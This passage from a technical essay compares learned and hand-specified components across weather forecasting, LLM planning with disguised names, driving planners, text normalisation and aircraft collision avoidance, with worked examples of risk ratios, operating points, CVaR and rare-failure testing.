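| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression did better with 78 patients per predictor, and equal weights did better with nine students per predictor, as expected from the formula. In the third case, equal weights did better even with 37 students per predictor. Equal weights were probably close to the best weights there, which would make $B$ small and the break-even point late.

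Equal weights work well when the predictors tend to rise and fall together, since many weightings then rank people in nearly the same order. They also require knowing whether a high value of each predictor counts for or against the outcome. School grades meet this requirement, but the pixels in a photograph don't, because a bright pixel counts neither for nor against the presence of a dog. This helps explain why hand-set rules can compete with learned models in admissions but have clearly lost to them in image recognition.

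### Sutton's argument and the best reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He notes that computing has become exponentially cheaper for decades. When researchers write their own understanding of a problem into a program, it improves quickly but then levels off, and the added structure can make it harder to use more computing later. Sutton argues that general methods, namely search and learning, keep improving as computing grows and overtake the specialised ones over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

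Stockfish's change from a hand-written evaluation function to a neural network fits this pattern. The rule's $B$ stays fixed, while cheaper computing lets developers process more examples and use models with less bias.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still put much knowledge into learned systems, for instance by designing image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton can accept much of this, since he opposes building in detailed knowledge of a subject rather than every design choice.

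Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, gave a stronger reply the same year in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*, pointing to the trade-off between bias and variance. Developers need few assumptions if they have enough data. Otherwise, human knowledge has to fill the gap, because cheaper computing does not by itself supply the missing data.

Computing can replace collected data when a program can generate realistic examples. A Go program can play against itself millions of times because the rules of Go are exact and easy to simulate. Weather services cannot go back and collect more observations from the 1980s. They can generate additional weather with a physical simulation, but a network trained on it learns from equations that people wrote.

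Sutton and Welling mostly answer different questions. Sutton's argument is a good guide for a research programme that can wait for cheaper computing and can get plenty of examples. A company that has 150 examples and must choose a component this year should start with Welling's argument.

### Outside the training conditions

The break-even formula leaves out distribution shift, because it takes $B$ and the fitted model's error from the same conditions. A straight line fitted to data shows what happens elsewhere. The variance of its prediction at a point $x$ is

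$$s^2\left[\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right]$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input in training. With 200 examples, a noise variance of 1 and inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 0.005 at the average input and 0.13 at five standard deviations from it. A hundred times as many examples would reduce the second figure to 0.0013.

A straight line fitted to training data is biased outside the range of that data if the true relationship bends there, and more data from the same range cannot remove the bias. A hand-specified component has the same problem if its author's assumptions stop holding. Which component works better under the new conditions depends on what stays true after the change, so researchers have to test it.

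### Weather records

Weather forecasting is a very large test. A forecast model takes an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state at later times. Physical models use equations that scientists wrote for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which a supercomputer solves step by step. Learned models are neural networks trained on past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather based on observations and a physical model.

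*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It defines a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

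Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES for most lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather it describes). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three networks forecast wind speed better than HRES for nearly all lead times.

For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physical model HRES had smaller errors than every network at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, though far less than the networks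 did.

### Misses and false alarms

Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms happen on days that aren't counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran other checks. In one, they compared errors only where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

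Zhang has since co-written a study that qualifies the original result. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three networks on 2022, starting all four from the same data and checking them against the same data. For every 100 heat records that occurred, their published rates imply the following counts:

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Records missed |
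|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues measured errors only on records that occurred, HRES generally had the smallest errors. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three networks at longer lead times. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and a heat-warning service might prefer the opposite weighting.

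The models make different errors partly because they predict different things. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. For example, if the record is 40°C and a day has a 30% chance of reaching 41°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C, the average is 37.5°C, so a perfect network never forecasts a record. A physical model that simulates one outcome at random, with the correct probabilities, forecasts a record 30% of the time. Over 100 such days, it correctly forecasts nine of the 30 records and gives 21 false alarms. Its mean squared error is also twice the network's, 10.5 compared with 5.25.

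Researchers can reduce this difference by using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts to turn each model's forecasts into probabilities. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) did this and found that GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time in the study. This comparison measures how much information a forecast contains after correction, and people who read the uncorrected forecast do not get that benefit.

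### Networks that forecast probabilities

Some newer networks produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team behind the original comparison suspected in June that these networks would have similar trouble with records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, have since tested two of them on heat over land in 2022 and found that they did not have this trouble.

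One study compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the European Centre's physical ensemble, both with and without a simple statistical correction fitted for each place to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Weather services commonly apply such corrections before publishing a forecast.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|
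| Physical | 39–45% | Baseline |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

On the records, the average forecast of the physical ensemble had an error of 2.8 to 4.1°C across lead times from 12 to 120 hours, and the other three ensembles had errors of 1.4 to 2.9°C. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The improvements are for forecasts three days ahead.

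The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the networks. Much of the physical model's deficit on that measure was therefore local error that simple statistics could fix. But the corrected ensemble missed so few partly because it predicted about 39% more records than occurred, which is why the networks still had better Brier scores.

The result also depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues first used the starting data of the European Centre's forecasts, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. The networks lost most of their advantage when measured against ERA5, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The networks did better again when measured against 5,778 weather stations, by 7% and 10% three days ahead and by more for the forecasts 12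 hours later. The station results deserve the most weight because neither network trained directly on station measurements.

The original finding therefore still holds for networks that output a single average, when judged by their error on observed records, but it no longer describes the best learned forecasts of heat. Wessel and colleagues tested one year and one variable, so it is still unknown how well the kind of network they tested forecasts record cold, wind and tropical cyclones.

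These tests are also easier than forecasting truly unfamiliar conditions. A record temperature for London is ordinary in Madrid, and a network that applies the same parameters everywhere may have learned from places where such temperatures were common. GraphCast and Aurora also trained on some data from after 2017, so a "record" in 2022 may not exceed everything in their training data.

### Planning with disguised names

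In the heuristics study described earlier, language models wrote code for a planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), by the same researchers, tests whether language models can produce the plans themselves. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and compared the language models with LAMA, a standard classical planner, and with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A separate program checked every plan the language models produced. The researchers have since extended the paper with models from 2026.

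The researchers then replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string. An instruction to drive a truck from Paris to London became meaningless text, although the task's logical structure stayed the same. Classical planners do not use the meaning of names, so the renaming cannot change their results.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with disguised names |
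|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA when the tasks used ordinary names but fell well behind it when the names were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with disguised names and still beat LAMA and DecStar. The older GPT-3.5 had solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 had solved 20, so the general method has caught up very quickly, as Sutton would expect. On this evidence, sensitivity to unfamiliar names was largely a weakness of particular models that later ones have mostly overcome.

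Disguising the names may not make a task unfamiliar. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If memory of those domains explained its success on the disguised tasks, it should have lost fewer tasks there than in the other four domains when the names were disguised. It lost seven in each group, which is 7% of the tasks it had solved in the recognised domains and 5% in the others.

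The totals also hide large differences between domains. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack and LAMA solved 18, while in Rovers Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. For a user with a single kind of task, the result in the closest domain is more useful than the total.

The language models used far more computing than the classical planners. Each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and usually solved a task within seconds, although it had up to 30 minutes. DeepSeek R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time. If a formal description of the task already exists, a classical planner remains the sensible first choice, and a language model is worth trying on tasks the planner fails to solve.

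### Where hand-written rules fail

Rules can fail just as badly in unfamiliar conditions. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built a driving benchmark, interPlan, by changing recorded nuPlan scenarios. They added parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road, or moved the destination so the car had to change lanes. The benchmark has ten scenarios of each of eight types, and none of the planners trained on them.

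Le Large and colleagues list the scores of a rule-based and a learned planner on interPlan and on the ordinary Val14 scenarios, both in reactive traffic:

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.12 | 41.23 | 50.89 |
| FlowDrive (learned) | 85.37 | 36.96 | 48.41 |

Both planners lost more than half their score on interPlan, and PDM-Closed's lead shrank from 6.75 points to 4.27. One scenario counts for up to 1.25 points on interPlan, so the remaining lead could come from as few as four scenarios.

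PDM-Closed fails mostly because it has no hand-written rule for the situation. It follows the centre of its lane and can shift at most a metre to the side, which is enough to pass some parked cars but not to get around a blocked lane. In Hallgarten and colleagues' test, it scored 74 for edging around parked vehicles, 9 for overtaking them through the oncoming lane and 0 at accident sites.

A constant that suits ordinary traffic can also fail in other conditions. PDM-Closed looks only two seconds ahead when it compares possible speeds. In two of the ten scenarios with pedestrians stepping into the road, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. The simpler IDM planner scored 66 on these scenarios, while PDM-Closed scored 48.

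The two kinds of planner also tend to fail differently. In the 30 scenarios that required a lane change, Hallgarten and colleagues recorded these shares:

| Planner | No collision | Stayed on the road | Reached the right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| IDM (rules) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | 80% | 93% | 52% |
| DTPP (learned) | 93% | 60% | 33% |
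| GameFormer (learned) | 87% | 30% | 30% |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 47% | 30% | 30% |

The two planners without a lane-change rule caused no collisions but never reached their destinations. PDM-Closed still scored about 62 points in these scenarios because the metric rewards safe and comfortable driving. Engineers can write the missing rule. With it, IDM reached the right lane about half the time but also began to collide with other cars. Some of those collisions happened because the rule relied on vehicles approaching from behind to brake.

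The learned planners in this table are older than FlowDrive, so their collision rates do not represent those of current planners. The table still shows why a drop in score needs explaining, because the car may have waited behind an obstacle, which is a nuisance, or left the road, which is dangerous.

### Building a shift test that is not aimed at one side

All three tests favour one component over the other. Record-breaking weather is by definition outside the range of the networks' main training data, while the equations of motion have no such range. Disguising names can harm only a planner that uses them. Hallgarten and colleagues included lane-change scenarios, 30 of the 80, partly because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. Such tests are good at exposing a suspected weakness, but a fair comparison has to test the assumptions of both components.

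Testers can start by listing how conditions where the system will work are likely to differ from those the learned and hand-specified components were built for, using incident reports, maintenance records and operators' experience. They should finish this list before they see any results. For each difference, they then note which component's assumptions it breaks. For example, a blocked lane breaks PDM-Closed's assumption that a usable path lies near the centre of the lane. A car that starts a metre to one side is a problem for a planner that learned from drivers who stayed in the middle. A wet road can cause problems for both, since the braking distances in the rules and in the recordings may be too short. If nearly all the differences affect the same component, the testers should check whether the list reflects real conditions or their own expectations.

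Evaluators should select test cases by their conditions and never by one component's results. Suppose planners A and B each fail on 5% of cases, independently of each other. On the cases where A failed, A's failure rate is 100% and B's is still 5%, although the planners are equally good. Hallgarten and colleagues considered collecting hard cases by a planner's low scores and found 51 scenarios in Val14 where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulation was at fault, for example because the car began off the road. In another eight, the simulated traffic did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light.

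A human driver or a third program also has to attempt each case to show that it is solvable. A drive recorded before the changes can't replace this test. The recorded human drives score 14.76 on interPlan, presumably because the drivers were not responding to the new obstacles and destinations.

Where possible, the testers should increase each change in steps, starting from zero. Zhang and colleagues similarly plotted forecast errors against the margin by which each record was broken. Such a plot shows how quickly each component gets worse and whether their ranking reverses. If the true answer is uncertain, as with the two sets of weather data, the testers should score the components again using a second source.

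As with Val14's scenario types, the choice of component also depends on how common the unfamiliar conditions will be. If one component leads by $g$ points in ordinary conditions and trails by $h$ points in unfamiliar ones, the two have the same average when the unfamiliar conditions make up a share

$$p=\frac{g}{g+h}$$

of its use. In Peng and colleagues' learned traffic, PDM-Closed led Diffusion Planner by 2.2 points on random scenarios and trailed it by 8.4 on hard ones. The break-even share is 2.2 ÷ 10.6, or about 21%. Hard scenarios probably make up less than that on most routes, so PDM-Closed would have the higher average score.

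## Measures that suit safety

A component can have a higher average score and still be more dangerous, because an average does not show how serious each failure was. Suppose component A makes 100 harmless mistakes in 10,000 cases, while component B makes 60 mistakes, five of which injure someone. B is right 99.4% of the time and A 99.0%, but A is the better choice for a safety task.

### Wrong numbers in synthetic speech

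Before a speech synthesiser can read a text aloud, it has to turn written forms into words, a step called text normalisation. For example, "123" becomes "one hundred twenty-three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty-three" in "123 King Avenue". Commercial systems long relied on hand-written grammars for each language.

In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016), Richard Sproat and Navdeep Jaitly of Google tried to replace the grammars with recurrent neural networks. They trained the networks on data from an existing text normalisation system. Some of the networks were very accurate overall, but they occasionally produced a wrong number or unit. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, a 2019 paper by Hao Zhang, Sproat and others, gives the example of "3 cm" read as "three kilometers".

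Overall accuracy was a poor guide for two reasons. Most words in a text need no change, so a system gets them right by copying them. If 70 of 1,000 words and symbols need changing and a system gets 65 of those right, its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but only 93% on the cases that matter. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A listener can still find the house if the synthesiser says "one hundred twenty-three King Avenue", but someone who hears the wrong unit may have no way of knowing it is wrong. The 2019 paper calls such errors "unrecoverable".

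To prevent these errors, the researchers added a covering grammar, which lists the acceptable readings of an expression. The grammar permits "three centimeters" for "3 cm" but excludes kilometers. The network picks the permitted reading that best fits the sentence. It can still choose the wrong reading of a house number, and a gap in the grammar can block a correct reading.

In 2023, *A Chat About Boring Problems*, by Yang Zhang, Travis Bartley and others, reported that large language models, given a few examples, made about 40% fewer errors than leading text normalisation systems. The paper also proposed a new classification of the errors, which is still needed because a system can make fewer errors overall but get more quantities wrong.

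### Weighting failures by severity

One remedy is to give each type of failure a cost. If failure type $k$ has probability $p_k$ and cost $c_k$, the expected loss per case is

$$L=\sum_k c_k\,p_k$$

Take two invented normalisation systems, and let a clumsy reading cost 1 and a wrong quantity 100:

| Per 10,000 expressions | Clumsy readings | Wrong quantities | All errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
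| System A | 50 | 1 | 51 | 150 |
| System B | 20 | 4 | 24 | 420 |

B makes fewer than half as many errors as A, but their weighted total is almost three times as high. The weight of 100 is open to dispute, so it helps to also report the weight at which the ranking changes. A makes 30 more clumsy readings and B makes three more wrong quantities, so A is better if a wrong quantity is worse than ten clumsy readings. Most people could agree that it is, even if they disagree about the exact weight.

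In a weighted sum, enough small improvements can outweigh an extra accident, so aviation regulators limit the probability of failure separately for each class of severity. As Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to one in 1,000 per flight hour. More serious failures have lower limits. Developers can still use a weighted sum to choose among the components that meet every limit.

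### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

Collisions between airliners are too rare, even in most simulations, to be used for comparing two collision-avoidance systems. Researchers instead count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulation can then treat each aircraft as a point. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision.

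The *risk ratio* compares flying with the system to flying without it:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

A risk ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and lower is better. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (a ratio of 0.016) when both carry it and both crews follow the advisories. When two systems are compared on the same encounters, the probability of a near collision without a system cancels out, so a rival's risk relative to TCAS is its probability of a near collision divided by that of TCAS.

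The risk ratio combines near collisions that a system fails to prevent with those it causes between aircraft that would have passed safely. Suppose that 1,000 near collisions would occur without a system. If one logic leaves 100 unresolved and causes 20 new ones, while another leaves 60 and causes 60, both have a risk ratio of 0.12. Regulators would have more questions about the second logic. Safe encounters greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small chance of causing a near collision can add up. Evaluations should therefore report the two kinds of failure separately.

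A fixed boundary also discards information, since aircraft that pass 501 feet apart count as safe. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem with minimum separation distances. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the industry body for air traffic services, notes that some encounters that respect the minimum are still hazardous and some breaches carry little risk. Recording the smallest distance in each encounter, instead of only whether the aircraft crossed the boundary, preserves how close they came.

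### TCAS against ACAS Xa

ACAS Xa is the airliner version of ACAS X, and it takes the same inputs and issues the same advisories as TCAS. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, list results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of TCAS 7.1 and a development version of ACAS Xa, 0.10.3:

| Measure and encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
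| Near collisions per 10,000, LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 10,000, SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | 17% |
| Near collisions per 10,000, SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54% |
| Alerts, TRAMS | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Alerts in level flight 500 feet apart, TRAMS | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Aircraft crossing in altitude, TRAMS | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
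| Reversed advisories, TRAMS | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

TCAS avoided a near collision in 99.978% of encounters on LLCEM, one of the encounter models fitted to US radar tracks, and ACAS Xa did so in 99.983%. ACAS Xa had a fifth fewer near collisions, but the systems look the same when measured by accuracy.

The 54% reduction on SA01 encounters is a weaker guide to everyday flying. These encounters are about 190 times as likely to end in a near collision as LLCEM ones. The set is named after a known problem with how TCAS reverses advisories, so the large reduction mainly shows that ACAS Xa handles that problem better.

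The safety and alert figures have to be read together because either is easy to improve alone. A logic that never alerts produces no nuisance alerts and has a risk ratio of 1. One that alerts whenever another aircraft is nearby may have a very low risk ratio in simulation, where the pilot always obeys, but real crews would lose trust in it and might respond late or not at all. ACAS Xa reduced both near collisions and alerts overall, so on these figures it is an improvement regardless of how one weighs alerts against near collisions.

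The other measures depend partly on the number of alerts. ACAS Xa reversed 4.6 advisories per 1,000 alerts and TCAS reversed 4.1, so ACAS Xa had fewer reversals in total because it issued fewer alerts. Crews still benefit from the lower total. The alert count also includes justified alerts. Katz and colleagues write that the main measure of operational suitability today is how often a system alerts in encounters that pose no safety problem, followed by disruptive alerts, reversals and altitude crossings.

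### The later European test

The figures Lee and colleagues list date from 2018 and describe a version that was not final. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, tested a later version against TCAS 7.1 for its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a model based on 12 million hours of European radar data.

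It measured safety on encounters in which the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally, and alerts on recorded encounters and on simulated ones with the aircraft up to five nautical miles apart. Using separate sets makes sense because nearly every alert in the first would be justified, whereas the second contains many encounters in which an alert would only disturb the crew. The safety and alert figures therefore come from different encounters, as they do in the American results.

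When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa had a safety benefit over TCAS of 16% to 24%, depending on whether the intruder broadcast its position. When one pilot did not follow them, the benefit was about 47%. A comparison that assumed every pilot obeyed would therefore have missed much of the advantage in encounters like the one over Überlingen. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories.

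TCAS did better on several narrower measures:

- Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was more effective when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The difference was about a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall benefit.
- TCAS issued a resolution advisory in 97% of very close encounters and ACAS Xa in 85%. The encounters without one were all cases of very slow convergence, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories.
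- ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before a resolution advisory in 104 encounters with an unequipped aircraft, compared with 71 for TCAS.
- ACAS Xa caused more vertical deviations of over 300 feet, which could occasionally trigger an advisory aboard a third aircraft.

EUROCONTROL concluded that ACAS Xa was acceptable for European operations. That conclusion is reasonable given the results, but a single risk ratio would not have shown the altitude band in which TCAS was safer.

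International rules now cover both systems. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced provisions for ACAS X, applicable from 3 November 2022. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists only TCAS 7.1 and ACAS Xa, with its companion version Xo, as meeting Europe's current mandate. As of 2025, the versions for drones and other aircraft were not approved in Europe.

### Comparing at the same operating point

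ACAS Xa was better on both main measures, but often one component misses fewer dangers while the other raises fewer false alarms. That split may come only from the *operating point*, the setting that determines how a component trades one error for the other. The operating point includes the 25-second alert threshold in TCAS and the penalty assigned to an alert in ACAS X.

Consider two invented hazard detectors, each tested at several thresholds:

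| Dangerous cases missed | False alarms by A | False alarms by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 12% |
| 1% | 9% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% | 5% |

Suppose A's default threshold misses 5% of dangers and B's misses 1%. If one case in 100 is dangerous, A is right in 98% of cases and B in 92%, because accuracy depends mostly on the safe cases. But if at most 1% of dangers can be missed, A needs a lower threshold, which makes it raise more false alarms than B. At a limit of 0.1%, A raises 2.5 times as many as B.

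A fair test therefore sets both components to the same miss rate and compares their false alarms, or the reverse. Testers should choose the thresholds on validation cases, as with other settings. If the acceptable miss rate is still unknown, they can plot the whole trade-off curve for each component. If one curve is lower everywhere, that component is better. If the curves cross, as they do here, the choice depends on the acceptable miss rate. The area under the curve, a common summary, averages over all thresholds, so it may favor A for its performance at miss rates that no safety engineer would accept.

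The TCAS and ACAS Xa figures cover only one setting of each system. Making TCAS alert half as often would presumably raise its near-collision rate, so at equal alert rates ACAS Xa's advantage would probably be larger than the published one. Confirming this would require testing both systems at a range of settings on the same encounters.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Some losses have degrees, such as the speed of an impact or the damage to a machine. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. For a loss $L$ and a level $\alpha$, here 0.95, the general formula is

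$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{E[\max(L-t,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

When test results are equally likely, conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95% level is the average of the largest 5% of losses. Suppose that controller A causes a loss of 1 on each of 100 runs, while controller B causes no loss on 97 runs and a loss of 20 on the other three. B has the lower average loss, 0.6 against 1. But its five worst runs have losses of 20, 20, 20, 0 and 0, so its CVaR is 12, while A's is 1. The 95th percentile would not have revealed B's large losses, because B's 95th-smallest loss is 0.

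CVaR adds no information beyond the event's probability when the loss is a rare yes-or-no event. If a near collision counts as a loss of 1 and its probability $p$ is smaller than the share of cases in the tail, $1-\alpha$, then CVaR is $p/(1-\alpha)$. For the worst 1% of LLCEM encounters, CVaR is 0.0218 for TCAS and 0.0174 for ACAS Xa, the same ratio as their near-collision probabilities. Using CVaR for collision avoidance therefore requires a graded loss, for example one that rises as the smallest distance between the aircraft falls.

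The size of the tail also affects the result. The worst 5% of runs may include many minor failures, while the worst 1% of 1,000 runs contains only ten, so a few unusual cases can decide the ranking. CVaR is therefore worth reporting at two or three levels, alongside the number of severe failures. nuPlan-R's success rate is a cruder alternative that separates complete failures from low scores.

### From component errors to system risk

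A component's error rate affects safety only through how the rest of the system handles each error. Pai shows how to relate error rate to safety for a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft before the aircraft enters a prohibited area. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in camera images, and a fixed rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of twelve images.

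The calculation starts with the aircraft and works down to the network. A faulty warning is a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking for signs. Earlier work used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to an accident or malfunction, to set the allowed probability of missed signs at 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this figure to set a limit of 2 in 10,000 for failing to confirm a sign.

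The rule fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image is missed with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{sign not confirmed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The failure probability is 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10% of images, which lowers this probability to 0.5 in 10,000. So a network that detects a sign in only 90% of images can be part of a system that confirms 99.995% of signs.

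Small differences in the network's miss rate also have a large effect on the system. Raising the miss rate per image from 10% to 12.4% makes the system four times as likely to miss a sign. The confirmation rule matters as much as the network. If the rule required five detections, the system could tolerate a network that missed about 17% of images, but if it required seven, only about 8%. However, requiring fewer detections makes false warnings more likely. Pai leaves false detections for future work and acknowledges that the present requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

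The formula assumes independent errors, but the twelve images show the same sign within a few seconds. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all twelve images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten, about 2,000 times the calculated risk.

Even a small amount of clustering can reverse a ranking. Suppose network A misses 10% of images at random. Network B misses only 2% at random, but it misses every image of one sign in 1,000, perhaps because of dirt or an unusual design:

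| Network | Images missed | Signs not confirmed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A, independent errors | 10% | 0.5 |
| B, some errors clustered | 2.1% | 10 |

B is much more accurate per image, yet the system with B fails 20 times as often and exceeds the limit fivefold. Pai recognises that real images are not independent and defends assuming independence only for setting requirements. Testers must use realistic, correlated images and check the limit for whole signs as well as the limit per image. The check on whole signs matters most because B would easily pass a test of single images.

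The same reasoning applies to learned and hand-specified components. A rule that recognises signs by their colour may fail on every image of a faded sign. When comparing the two, testers should count failures over the sequence that matters for the system, such as all the images of one sign, an encounter or a journey.

### Should predictable failures count separately?

Engineers sometimes prefer a hand-specified component that fails more often because they know when it will fail. This can be a sound choice if they can act on that knowledge. Suppose that component A fails in 20 of 10,000 cases, 18 of them under a condition that its developers identified in advance and that covers 500 cases. Component B fails in only 10 of the 10,000, but with no known pattern. If the system hands those 500 cases to a slower fallback that fails in 0.4% of them, the total falls to four failures, two by the fallback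 and two by A, compared with ten for B.

Testers don't need to add a bonus for predictability here, because its benefit already appears in the failure count of the whole system. If nobody can act on the warning, a predictable accident does as much harm as an unpredictable one. A separate measure of predictability is useful mainly before a fallback exists. Testers can then report the share of failures that occur under the conditions the developer named (90% for A) and the share of all cases those conditions cover (5%). They need both figures, since a developer who named every possible condition would predict 100% of the failures. The developer must also name the conditions before the test, because almost any failure looks predictable afterwards.

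An engineer can read every rule in a system and still not foresee some of its failures. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters that ended in a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS Xa. In one, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed in altitude. Following the advisories brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but because the pilots took time to react, the aircraft crossed a second time and then a third, which ended in a near collision.

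The optimised table has some weaknesses. ACAS Xa tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Lee and colleagues found an encounter in which one aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and the earlier TCAS advisories prevented a near collision but those from ACAS Xa did not. They consider such manoeuvres very rare. ACAS Xa also gives no resolution advisory in some slow encounters, and EUROCONTROL recommended telling pilots about this in training.

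## Estimating and finding rare failures

A component can pass 2,000 tests in a row and still have a failure rate of one in 700. Anyone comparing two components on serious failures therefore has to work out how many tests are enough, and what to do when running that many is impractical.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ in each test, independently of the other tests. It then passes all of $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

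$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

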